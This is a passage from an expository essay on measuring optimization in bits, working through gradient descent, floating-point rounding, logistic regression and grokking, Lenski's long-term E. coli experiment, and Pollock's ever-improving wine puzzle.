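Local search on tours isn't always this successful. For some sets of distances, 2-Opt and 3-Opt have one best tour and exponentially many local optima, all longer than the best by an exponential factor. Even if going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, the worst choice of distances and starting tour can leave 2-Opt stuck at a tour about √N/4 times as long as the best, where N is the number of cities. For 1,000 cities, that is about eight times as long.

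Results are also much worse if the distances are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so that the cities don't form a map. With 1,000 cities and a random start, 2-Opt stops 290 per cent above the bound, which is very close to the best length for these problems. When 2-Opt starts from greedy tours, the excess grows from 34 per cent for 100 cities to 150 per cent for about 32,000. On the random maps, the excess stays close to 5 per cent from 100 cities to a million.

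Yet even the 290 per cent tour scores very high in bits, typically at least 5,500. Its length is about 8, nearly four times the best tour's 2.04. The length of any particular tour is the sum of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the chance that such a sum is 8 or less is at most 8¹⁰⁰⁰/1000!, about 1 in 2⁵⁵⁰⁰.

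## Processes that approach a maximum only in the limit

A process that keeps approaching the best state without reaching it can gain bits indefinitely, even after its improvements are too small to matter, whereas a hill climber stuck on a low peak stops gaining bits when it halts.

### Ten bits a step

In a round bowl in d dimensions, a state is a list of d numbers, and its loss is the square of its distance r from the centre. Lower loss is better, so the states at least as good as one at distance r fill a ball of radius r. If the base distribution is uniform over a larger ball of radius R with the same centre, the smaller ball takes up a share (r/R)ᵈ of it, because a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. The state therefore scores d·log₂(R/r) bits.

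Gradient descent with a step size of 1/4 halves the distance at every step, and each halving adds d bits. This is a run in ten dimensions that starts at the edge of a ball of radius 1:

| Step | Distance | Loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000000000009 | 200 |

The first step lowers the loss by 0.75 and the tenth by about 0.000003, but each scores 10 bits. After the tenth step, less than a millionth of the original loss remains, yet later steps continue to add bits without limit.

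This happens because the formula uses only the ordering and the base distribution. If the value of a state were log₂(1/r) instead of minus its loss, the ordering would be the same and every step would gain exactly one unit of value. An engineer who would pay the same amount for each halving of an error would find the constant rate reasonable. The rate is misleading only if the loss, or something like it, measures what we care about. In that case, the number of bits doesn't help us decide when to stop.

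The figure of 10 bits also depends on the base distribution, though not on the radius R, since a larger ball adds the same number of bits to every state. If the base distribution instead picks a random direction and then a distance uniformly between 0 and R, the share of states at least as good is r/R, so halving the distance adds 1 bit in any number of dimensions.

In an elongated bowl, the slowest direction eventually determines how fast the loss falls. If gradient descent runs on the loss x² + 9y² with a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.1. Soon y is negligible, and the loss falls by only 19 per cent a step. The area of the set of states that are at least as good is proportional to the loss, so the process gains about 0.3 bits per step, whereas a process that only had to reduce y would gain more than 3.

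In the round bowl, every starting point except the centre gains 10 bits per step. Subtracting the average gain, as Altair's toolbox draft does, makes the corrected score 0 at all times, so it doesn't show that the rule works from every starting point.

### Faster and slower approaches

A process shows *linear convergence* when it multiplies its distance from the target by the same factor below 1 at every step. In the round bowl, such a process optimizes at a constant rate. Flint's square-root program nearly does this close to its target, where each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the error. With a uniform base distribution, it gains one bit about every 43 steps.

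If the distance at time t is instead R/t, starting at t = 1, the score is d·log₂(t). In ten dimensions, this process reaches 100 bits at t = 1,024 and 200 bits at about t = 1,000,000, while the halving process reaches the same scores in 10 and 20 steps. Its rate is roughly 14.4/t bits per step, or 0.014 at t = 1,000. The rate tends to zero, but the total grows without limit.

Gradient descent behaves roughly like this if the loss is the cube of the distance, because the slope then shrinks faster near the centre than it does with the square. The cube and the square rank the states identically, so the ordering can't explain why descent is so much slower with the cube. Unlike the eight-state climber, gradient descent responds to the size of the differences between states.

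Some processes speed up instead. Newton's method for the square root of two replaces an estimate x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1.5, the successive errors are 0.086, 0.0025, 0.000002 and 0.0000000000016. If the base distribution is uniform over all numbers within 1 of the root, these estimates score 3.5, 8.7, 18.8 and 39.2 bits. The score roughly doubles each time because each error is roughly proportional to the square of the one before. Altair calls exponential growth an extremely common pattern in optimization curves and suspects that there are theorems about which systems show it.

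Scoring in bits also distinguishes two processes that the definition by direction could not. The process that visits distances 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on improves at every step, like the halving process. But in ten dimensions with R = 2, it scores 0, 4.2, 6.8 and 8.3 bits at those distances, and its score always stays below 10. With a uniform base distribution, a process's score grows without limit only if the process gets arbitrarily close to the centre.

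By Altair's definition, all these processes are optimizing at every step, including those whose rate tends to zero. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he compares bits of optimization to an object's length, which measures how much of the object there is but doesn't define what an object is. On that view, a process still counts as optimizing when its rate is tiny.

### Infinitely many bits at the exact optimum

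We can't count states in a continuous space, so we have to base the score on the probability of doing at least as well by default. Under a uniform distribution over a ball, any single point has probability zero. The centre is the only best state, so the probability of doing at least as well as the centre is zero and its score is infinite. Gradient descent with a step size of 1/2 reaches the centre in one step and scores infinitely many bits, while the halving process never reaches it and its score stays finite at every step.

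A reader asked Altair how he would handle events that happen despite having probability zero, such as drawing one particular number from between 0 and 1. Altair said that, as far as he knew, measure theory, the mathematics behind continuous probability, had resolved the general paradox. The paradox hardly affects Yudkowsky's formula, which uses the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, rather than the probability of that exact outcome. If lower numbers are better, for example, drawing 0.25 scores 2 bits. Only drawing exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits, which Altair thinks is right because such a draw would be infinitely surprising.

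The reader had also considered the reply that the physical world probably has only finite precision, but didn't think it was enough. The reader argued that a solid framework should also work in a world with infinite precision, and that we should measure surprise relative to our own model of the world. Altair, who says he isn't a physicist, had the impression that physicists generally believe in infinite precision. He also guessed that adding a limit on precision would make the description of the standard model of particle physics longer.

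Altair's answer is convincing about surprise, but an infinite score is awkward as a measure of strength. A program that starts at the centre and stays there should gain 0 bits, but its gain is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Infinite scores also distort averages. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of landing exactly on the centre and otherwise does nothing, its average is infinite, which is higher than the halving process scores at any step.

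A small change to the base distribution removes the infinity. Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that the system would be exactly at the centre without any optimization, and spread the other 99 per cent evenly over the ball. The centre then scores 6.6 bits. In ten dimensions, the first step of the halving process adds 6.5 bits, and all the later steps together add the remaining 0.13. The reader's point about our model of the world matters here, since the score for the whole approach can be very high or close to zero depending on what we expected.

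Treating very good states as tied has a similar effect. If every state within 0.001 of the centre counts as equally good, the best possible score in the ball of radius 1 is about 99.7 bits, and the halving process reaches it at step 10.

### On a real computer

A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so a program that follows a fixed rule must eventually repeat a state. Once its steps become too small to store, gradient descent may land on the best number available or halt short of it. (It may also cycle among a few numbers.)

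*On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (2022) studies this for *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so larger numbers are further apart. One of its examples minimises (x − 1024)² with 8-bit numbers. These have three significant binary digits, so the ones around the target are 512, 640, 768, 896, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,536. The computer rounds each result to the nearest of these. If two are equally near, it chooses the one whose last significant binary digit is 0, so a result halfway between 768 and 896 becomes 768, and one halfway between 896 and 1,024 becomes 1,024.

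With a step size of 1/4, each step should halve the distance to 1,024. From 512, the program moves to 768 and then to 896. The next result is 960, which is halfway between 896 and 1,024 and rounds to 1,024. The program therefore reaches the exact minimum in three steps, although in exact arithmetic it would get closer forever without reaching it.

With a step size of 1/8, each step should remove a quarter of the distance to the target. The program moves from 512 to 640, and then to 736, which rounds to 768. The next result is 832, halfway between 768 and 896, and this time the tie goes back to 768. The program repeats this calculation forever and stays 256 short of the target, even though it could store two numbers closer to it. This agrees with the paper's general condition for stagnation, roughly that the step is no more than half the gap between neighbouring numbers and the current number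 ends in 0.

The program gets stuck at 768 because of its step size and the rounding, not because the function has a local minimum there. If we treat the nine numbers from 512 to 2,048 that it can store as equally likely, 1,024 scores 3.2 bits and 768 scores 1.2. No score is infinite, because there are finitely many states and each has a positive probability.

One remedy is *stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random and is more likely to choose the nearer number. From 768, the next result is 832, which rounds up to 896 half the time. From there, the next result is 928, which rounds up to 1,024 a quarter of the time. The program therefore needs six more steps on average to reach the minimum at 1,024, where it stays because the slope is zero.

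How close a program can get to an optimum also depends on where the optimum lies. *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method* (2023) points out that floating-point formats can store very small updates, so progress stops only when subtracting the update no longer changes the current estimate. With 64-bit numbers, the gap between adjacent values just below 1,024 is about 10⁻¹³, and the program loses any update much smaller than that. Near 0 the gaps are far smaller, and the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

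Starting from 1, the halving process that approaches 0 can therefore run for 1,074 steps before rounding affects it. A programmer could write this process either as gradient descent on x² or as a direct instruction to halve x, and both versions reach the smallest representable positive number at that step. The direct version then halves that number, and the result rounds to 0, which is the optimum. The gradient version first calculates an update of half that number. The update rounds to 0, so the program subtracts nothing and x stays at that number from then on. Even though only the direct version reaches the optimum, the search definition counts only the gradient version as an optimizer.

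### When to measure

To find the agent that best maximizes an ordering, we have to decide when to inspect the process, which is not obvious if it never ends. The critic of the ordinal approach who objected to the "never worse" test also raised this problem. If the process has a fixed last step, we can inspect it then. Otherwise we have to choose a time horizon, or choose a convergence test and inspect the process when it passes. The ordering doesn't determine either choice.

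Both choices can change the ranking. Compare the halving process with one whose distance after n steps is 1/(n + 1)², so that both start at 1. The second process is ahead after five steps, at 1/36 against 1/32, but the halving process is ahead after six, at 1/64 against 1/49, and stays ahead. If convergence means getting closer than 0.1, the second process converges first, after three steps rather than four, but if it means getting closer than 0.01, the halving process does, after seven steps rather than ten.

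Many programs stop instead when a step no longer improves things much. This favours processes that take large steps near the end. If we stop when a step reduces the distance by less than 0.0001, the halving process ends at a distance of about 0.00006. A process whose distance is 1/t after t steps ends at about 0.01, more than 160 times as far away, although it too would get as close as we like if it kept running.

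We can't avoid choosing a moment by averaging over all the states on the trajectory, because an ordering alone has no numbers to average. The critic considers numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the worst upwards, but finds this an unjustified hack because it makes all the gaps between neighbouring states equal for no reason. The numbering also can't work for the bowl, which has too many states to list this way.

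The remaining option is to pick one visited state by its rank, such as the minimum, maximum or median. Over the seven moments of the earlier simulated-annealing run, the stuck climber has the better minimum (2 against 1) and median (7 against 4), but annealing has the better maximum (9 against 7). The critic dislikes the minimum because it favours whichever agent lets the state degrade least. More generally, a high quantile favours an agent that tries to reach the peak once, while a low quantile favours one that keeps what it has achieved.

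These options are even less helpful for asymptotic processes. The halving process has its minimum at its starting state, so on that measure it ties with every process that starts there and never gets worse. It has no maximum, because every state is followed by a better one. Any finite stretch has a median, but we can bring it as close to the centre as we like by lengthening the stretch. The same is true of the process at distance 1/t, so in the long run we can't use the median to distinguish fast convergence from slow.

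The critic also suggests dividing the trajectory into episodes and ranking those. As with the equal blocks of the annealing run, the result depends on where we divide the trajectory. We still have to choose how to rank the states within an episode, which was the original problem.

Bits do give us numbers to add up, but the total for an endless process may be infinite. We can prevent this by *discounting*, which gives later steps less weight. In ten dimensions, if each step counts half as much as the one before, the halving process totals 20 and the process at 1/(n + 1)² totals about 29. If each step counts nine-tenths as much, the totals are 900 and about 540. So which process has the higher total depends on the discount, just as the earlier comparison depended on the horizon. The critic also notes that we would now be maximizing a sum of rewards, which casts doubt on how useful the bare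 ordering was. Altair's correction for average gains doesn't help, because it still compares agents at a fixed future step.

### Later states and processes without a last one

Altair replied that he never combines states across a trajectory, because once we know how good a later state is, the goodness of earlier ones makes no further difference. If an agent cares about a past event, its memory of the event is part of the present state, so the ordering can account for it. He added that this is less clear in the critic's version, which separates the agent from its environment and ranks only the environment's states.

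This answer works well for a process that halts. It explains why the annealing run beats the stuck climber despite its worse median, because its final value of 9 is better than the climber's 7 and its earlier dip no longer matters. But the halving process has no last state, so whichever state we choose, a later one makes it irrelevant. Even if we don't combine states, we still need to choose a time at which to evaluate the process.

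One way to extend the idea, which Altair does not propose, is to call one process better than another if it is ahead at every step from some point on. This requires only the ordering. The halving process is better than the one at 1/(n + 1)² because it is ahead from step six onwards. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way. If a process is half as far from the maximum as the halving process on even steps and twice as far on odd steps, neither stays ahead.

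The rule also ignores any finite delay. A process could do nothing for a million steps and then divide its distance from the maximum by four at each step. It would overtake the halving process just after step two million and count as better, so the rule doesn't help anyone who needs a result sooner. In the recurrent physical systems described earlier, a permanent lead may never occur, so we need to set a horizon that falls before the improvement disappears.

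Researchers who test optimization software face the same choice. They can fix a budget and compare the results, which amounts to choosing a horizon, but they often fix a target instead and compare how long each program takes to reach it. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) take the second approach for their benchmarking platform, counting function evaluations until a program reaches one or more targets. They argue that no other available measure has such a general and meaningful quantitative interpretation. A companion paper, also called *COCO* (2016), notes that runtimes lie on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one program is twice as fast as another. A ranking by quality after a fixed budget doesn't support such comparisons.

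Fixed targets suit the ordinal approach because "at least as good as this state" can be checked without numerical values, and the only numbers needed are runtimes. Someone still has to choose the targets, but using several shows where the ranking changes, as it did between 0.1 and 0.01 above. The platform also allows for missing runtimes. Starting from state 1, the eight-state climber reaches a target value of 7 in two steps but never reaches 9, so it has no runtime for 9. In exact arithmetic, the halving process has a finite runtime for every distance above zero but none for the centre.

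## Processes that never reach a maximum

The halving process has a best state and gets as close to it as we like without ever reaching it. Other processes have no best state, or have one so far away that they will never get near it. These two cases can look the same to an outside observer.

### A classifier whose weights grow without limit

*Logistic regression* is a standard way to sort examples into two classes. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds the results. The sign of the total gives the predicted class, and its size gives the confidence of the prediction. If the total is m in favour of the correct class (so m is negative when the prediction is wrong), the loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The loss shrinks as m grows but never reaches 0.

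If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the examples are *linearly separable* and the training problem has no best state. Doubling those weights doubles every m and lowers the loss on every example. The loss can be brought as close to 0 as we like, but no finite weights make it exactly 0.

On separable data, gradient descent can't get stuck. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues point out that from any setting of the weights, a small move in the direction of a separating setting lowers the loss on every example, so the slope is never zero. They prove that with a small enough step size, the loss tends to 0 from any starting point while the weights grow without bound.

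The direction of the weights does settle. After t steps, the weights are roughly a fixed list of numbers multiplied by ln t, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This list gives the *maximum-margin* boundary between the classes, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The program has no explicit instruction to find this boundary. As the weights grow, the nearest examples, which have the smallest m, come to dominate the slope because e^(−m) is much larger for them than for the rest, and they eventually determine the direction of every step.

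The direction converges very slowly. For almost all datasets, its error shrinks like 1/ln t, so each halving requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the separable case, where only the direction has a limit, with fitting a line to data, where finite solutions exist.

What Flint's definition implies here depends on how we describe the state. If the state is the full list of weights, the run eventually leaves every bounded region for good, so any target set has to stretch out to infinity, as "all weights with a loss below 0.001" does. If we keep only the direction, the definition fits very well, since all starts lead to a single target. (The direction alone doesn't determine the next step, though, so it isn't a full description of the system.)

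Altair's definition needs an ordering, and here the obvious candidates give different results. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tracked it from the 50th pass through the data to the 4,000th. The training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the overall size of the weights doubled. On new images, the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Their theory explains why the loss can rise. If the maximum-margin boundary puts a new example on the wrong side, growing weights make the classifier assign ever higher probability to the wrong answer, and the loss on that example grows like ln t. The run therefore moved up the ordering by errors on new images and down the ordering by loss on the same images. Soudry and colleagues advise using the errors to decide when to stop training.

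The arithmetic is easy with a single example that has a single feature equal to 1, because m is then just the weight w. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, w rises at the rate 1/(1 + e^w). If w starts at 0, w + e^w = t + 1 at time t. The weight reaches 10 after about 22,000 units of time, and 20 after about 485 million.

### When rounding stops the climb

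On a real computer, this climb ends. Once m is large enough, adding e^(−m) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so the computed loss is ln 1, which is 0. The slope for the correct class rounds to 0 as well. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this "Softmax Collapse", after the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the threshold at an m of about 5.5 for a common 16-bit format, 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. In exact arithmetic, the single weight would pass these values after about 250 units of time, 16 million, and nine million billion. (With 32-bit numbers and a step size of 1, the program would actually stall sooner, near 14.6, because its steps become too small to change the stored weight.)

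Prieto and colleagues found that this can stop a network from learning anything useful. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then tested them on pairs held out of training. On tasks like this, networks sometimes *grok*, meaning they fit the training pairs quickly and then, much later, suddenly start to get the test pairs right.

With 40 per cent of the pairs for training and nothing to keep the weights small, a network did no better than guessing on the test pairs. With more training pairs, test accuracy began to climb, then stopped when rounding errors set in. The errors set in later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. When the researchers set the slope for the correct class to zero by hand, learning stopped in much the same way, which is good evidence that rounding was the cause.

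If every training example passes the threshold, the computed loss is exactly 0, the lowest possible value. Rounding has therefore created a best state that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic, and the program has reached it if states are ranked by computed loss. The network may still do no better than chance on the test pairs.

Prieto and colleagues found that the weights get so large because, once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its steps mostly point along the weights it already has. These steps scale up the network's scores, which lowers the loss without changing any predictions. When the researchers removed this part of each step, the networks learned to handle the test pairs without the long delay.

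They also tried replacing the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for large scores. In the one-weight version, with the other class's score fixed at 0, the loss becomes ln(1 + 1/(w + 1)). This loss still has no minimum, but in 32-bit arithmetic the weight would have to reach about 17 million before the smaller term was lost to rounding. With this change, networks grokked without other help, and their weights kept growing.

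Barron and colleagues keep the usual loss but rewrite the calculation so that it never adds the tiny number to 1. They tested both versions on the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. With the standard code, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to 61 per cent, then fell to 23 per cent when the network hit the threshold. With the new code, accuracy rose smoothly to 85 per cent. The standard version got worse instead of halting because only the slope for the correct class had rounded to zero. When a few examples slipped back below the threshold, their slopes returned, and the Adam method, which divides each step by the recent size of the slope, took a huge step.

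We can also give the problem a best state by penalizing large weights. If we add 0.0005w² to the one-weight loss, the total has a minimum at a weight of about 5.2. Barron and colleagues found a similar balance in their networks. With *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the margin in favour of the correct class levelled off at a value that depended on a small constant in Adam's formula. The margin kept rising when they trained without weight decay.

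### Seventy-seven bits or five

How much optimization has the single weight achieved by the time it reaches 10? In the round bowl, we could assume a uniform base distribution over a large ball. An endless line has no uniform distribution, so here we have to say which weights we would expect if nothing were optimizing. These are the scores under four reasonable-looking choices, all symmetrical about 0:

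| Base distribution | Bits at w = 10 | Bits at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 77 | 294 |
| Logistic | 14.4 | 28.9 |
| Standard Cauchy | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The standard normal and Cauchy distributions are both bell-shaped curves centred on 0, but the Cauchy has far heavier tails. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ draws, while a standard Cauchy variable exceeds 10 about 3 per cent of the time. The same weight of 10 therefore gets 77 bits under the normal distribution and 5 under the Cauchy.

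The choice of distribution also changes the measured rate of optimization over time. Under the logistic distribution, the weight gains about one bit each time t doubles, so the rate falls roughly as 1/t. Under the Cauchy distribution, each further bit requires doubling the weight, which means squaring the time. Raising the weight from 10 to 20 takes 485 million units of time and earns one bit under the Cauchy distribution, but 217 bits under the standard normal.

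In the bowl, a larger ball added the same number of bits to every state, so the gain from one state to another didn't change. Here the gain depends on the base. The starting weight of 0 scores 1 bit in every row, so the run to 10 gains 76 bits with a standard normal base, but fewer than 2 if we make the bell curve ten times as wide.

The choice of base distribution can change which of two processes scores higher. Suppose one process always reaches a weight of 10, while another reaches 20 a third of the time and otherwise stays at 0. Under the standard normal, the second scores higher, averaging 99 bits to the first's 77. Under the Cauchy, the first scores higher, with 5.0 bits to the second's average of 2.7.

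Infinite scores can occur here too. If we were sure that the weight would lie between −5 and 5 without optimization, every weight above 5 would score infinitely many bits. The weight would pass 5 after about 152 units of time. The run would still improve much more after that, but its score would stay infinite.

The score depends on the ordering as much as on the base distribution. All these scores come from ranking weights by loss. If we instead rank weights only by whether the program gets its example right, every weight above 0 ties for best, so a best state exists and the run reaches it as soon as it leaves 0. The score is then 1 bit in every row of the table.

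### Does the measure depend on who is looking?

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that any measure based on prior expectations seems to imply that a system optimizes less as we learn more about how it works. If we write an optimization algorithm and know where it will end up, its result no longer surprises us, so on such a measure it would no longer be an optimizer. For example, anyone who has solved the equation for the single weight w expects it to be near 10 after 22,000 units of time, so a weight of 10 scores almost nothing.

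Altair replied that the base distribution is conditional. We ask how surprised we would be by the outcome if we believed no optimization process was present, even if we don't believe that. Knowing the algorithm makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't make the algorithm less of an optimizer.

The commenter wasn't satisfied and compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered with the comparison between bits and length described above. Another commenter thought this comparison failed because length belongs to the object, while the bits depend on somebody's picture of the world.

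This second commenter also argued that working out the default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the default distribution should reflect that. But to know how likely a taco is by default, we already have to know what makes it easy or hard to get, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Someone replied that Kolmogorov complexity could provide an objective basis, since an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water regardless of the observer.

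Altair's reply answers the first objection, because whoever scores the weight can set aside what they know about gradient flow and still use the measure. But it doesn't change the table above, since all four rows already assume that no optimization takes place. Two people who both follow his instructions can still disagree by more than 70 bits. Description length doesn't obviously settle the disagreement, because the normal and Cauchy distributions both have short formulas. His separation of the measure from the definition still holds. In exact arithmetic, the weight is moving up the ordering by loss at every moment, whichever row we choose.

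### Bacteria with no ceiling in sight

We can prove that the classifier has no best state, but for living things we may have only a record of improvement. The best such record comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium with a small supply of glucose, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold over roughly 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria survive, so an ancestor can later compete with its descendants in the same flask. A harmless genetic marker makes one side's colonies red and the other's white, so the researchers can count both before and after the competition. *Fitness* here is the ratio of the two growth rates.

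Fitness has risen ever more slowly, which is what we would expect if the bacteria were approaching a peak. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. If t is the number of generations and the ancestor has a fitness of 1, the best fits were:

- with a ceiling, 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), which approaches about 1.70 and gets halfway there by generation 4,431
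- without a ceiling, (0.00515t + 1) to the power 0.095

The second curve, a *power law*, fitted much better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the early generations, the curve with the ceiling consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them fairly accurately.

This curve has no ceiling, but it rises slowly enough to stay physically plausible for millions of generations. It reaches a fitness of 2 after about 286,000 generations, or almost 120 years at the experiment's pace, and a fitness of 3 after about 20 million generations, or some 8,500 years. The researchers noted that even millions of generations ahead, it predicts growth rates that some species of bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions.

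Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves on data that neither fit had used. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, sampled at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. They left out three populations that the standard method could no longer measure reliably. The curve with the ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent between the first and last samples, and the power law, which has no limit, predicted 3.9 per cent. The actual gain was 5.1 per cent, and all nine populations improved in both intervals.

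This is strong evidence against a ceiling of 1.70, but much weaker evidence that no ceiling exists. A population could follow the power law for 60,000 generations and still level off after 200,000. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between models of how mutations affect each other, including models in which they don't interact directly. The experiment's own summary, *Endless Adaptations*, claims only that fitness can rise "forever", or at least for a very long time.

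Another general reason to doubt that fitness has literally no maximum is that a genome of limited length can take only finitely many forms. If a constant environment gives each form a fitness, at least one form must be as fit as any other. But this assumes that the forms can be ranked by fitness. The researchers measure fitness through contests, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A population could then keep beating its predecessors for ever even though no form is the best.

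Lenski and colleagues had to assume that contests rank strains consistently, because their samples competed against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor. They cite an earlier study that ran hundreds of contests among samples from one population and found no significant departures from a consistent ranking. Their results also correlated well (0.82) with predictions based on the contests against the ancestor.

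The ranking depends on how we calculate fitness from a contest. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare two common methods. Both use the natural logarithm of how many times each side multiplies during a day's growth. Fitness *per cycle* is the descendant's logarithm minus the ancestor's, while fitness *per generation* is the descendant's logarithm divided by the ancestor's, minus 1. If population A multiplies 148-fold while the ancestor multiplies 55-fold, and population B multiplies 55-fold while the ancestor multiplies 22-fold, then A is fitter per cycle (0.99 against 0.92), but B is fitter per generation (0.30 against 0.25).

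Fink and Manhart reanalysed the competition data from 2013 and found the same long-term rise with both methods of calculating fitness. But the methods ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every point in time, and gave different results for which was the fittest overall. Fink and Manhart also simulated a hypothetical population that evolves to get less and less growth out of its food. Its fitness per cycle soon levels off, while its fitness per generation keeps rising. So whether a population has reached a maximum can depend on the fitness formula as well as on the bacteria.

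### A peak too far away

A third possibility is that a peak exists but the bacteria are nowhere near it. In 2019, Kaznatcheev argued that computational complexity limits what evolution can achieve. On this view, finding genotypes of high fitness is a computational problem, and some such problems are too hard for any process to solve in a reasonable time. On some landscapes, even the nearest local peak may then be out of reach.

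He had set out a version of the argument in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). It concerns *NK landscapes*, a standard model with N genes in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on the states of K others. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Finding a local peak on NK landscapes with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in a class called PLS, which covers searches for a solution that no small change improves.
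2. If some evolutionary process always reached a peak quickly on these landscapes, a computer could simulate it and so solve every problem in PLS quickly.
3. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in PLS have no quick solution.
4. So no evolutionary process reaches a local peak quickly on all of these landscapes.

"Quickly" means in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of genes. The conclusion covers any process that a computer can simulate efficiently, including ones that cross valleys or maintain many variants at once, but it depends on the third premise, which nobody has proved. Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscape does not depend on that premise, but it constrains only processes that always go uphill.

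The number of steps to a peak can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so even a modest landscape can take impractically long to climb. One landscape from Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues has 121 yes/no variables and an ascent of about 10.7 billion steps. At one step per generation and 6.6 generations a day, the ascent would take about 4.5 million years. A scientist who watched the first few decades would see steady improvement and no sign of a peak, as in Lenski's flasks.

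However, these worst-case results show only that hard landscapes exist, not whether any real organism lives on one. The student project *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) built a simulator to look for experimental support for Kaznatcheev's theory on both easy and hard landscapes, but simulations of artificial landscapes can't show which kind *E. coli* has. The landscapes are also fixed, while natural environments change, often faster than a long climb could finish.

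A process whose climb is infeasibly long still counts as an optimizer under a definition by direction, because it moves up the ordering at every step. The answer under Flint's definition depends on whether we set a time limit. If the target set is all the local peaks, a process that only goes uphill will eventually enter it from any start, so it is an optimizing system. But if we ask only what the system tends towards by some time T, as Flint suggests, then it isn't one for any realistic T, at least with that target.

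### Improving fitness and maximizing it

The philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes claims that natural selection improves fitness from claims that it maximizes fitness. The first are about the direction of change, and the second are about where it ends up. Lenski's data support a claim of improvement for these populations in these flasks. They can't establish maximization, since we don't know whether there is a maximum or whether the bacteria would ever reach it.

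Biologists have long known that a process can improve something without fully maximizing it. In 1932, Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a surface of peaks and valleys. According to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a central insight of this picture is that adaptation need not lead to the best state overall, because a population can become trapped on a lower peak. Such a population improved its fitness until it reached that peak, but maximized it only locally.

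Whether selection has improved a population depends on how we measure fitness. *The stagnation paradox* describes a common misreading of Lenski's experiment, which had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it. People often assume that because the evolved bacteria outcompete their ancestor, they would also outgrow it if each lived in its own flask. But when researchers grew them separately, the evolved populations produced fewer, though larger, cells than the ancestor did. Over decades, selection has made the populations better at competing against the ancestor while reducing the number of cells they produce in a flask.

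### The wine that keeps getting better

A puzzle from the philosopher John Pollock shows what can go wrong when someone has to choose and there is always a better option. An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day, forever, and must decide when to open it. On any given day, waiting until tomorrow would be better. But if they always wait, they never drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

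Suppose a person has a bottle of wine that is worth n/(n + 1) if they drink it on day n, so 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. The supremum of these values is 1, but no day attains it. As the planned day gets later, the plan's value approaches 1, but the limit of these plans is never drinking the wine, which is worth 0. Waiting one more day is always better, so if the person reasons correctly about that choice each morning, they never drink the wine and get the worst possible result.

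If each day of waiting carries a penalty, there is a best day. With a penalty of 0.01 a day, for example, the ninth day is best, with a net value of 0.81. Without a penalty, the owner can only pick a day that is good enough, knowing that the next would have been better.

Whether a person who waits forever to drink a wine that keeps improving is an optimizer depends on what we count as the state. If the state is the quality of the wine in the bottle, it moves up the ordering every day, which is optimization by Altair's definition. If the state is how much the owner has enjoyed the wine, it stays at 0.

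## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

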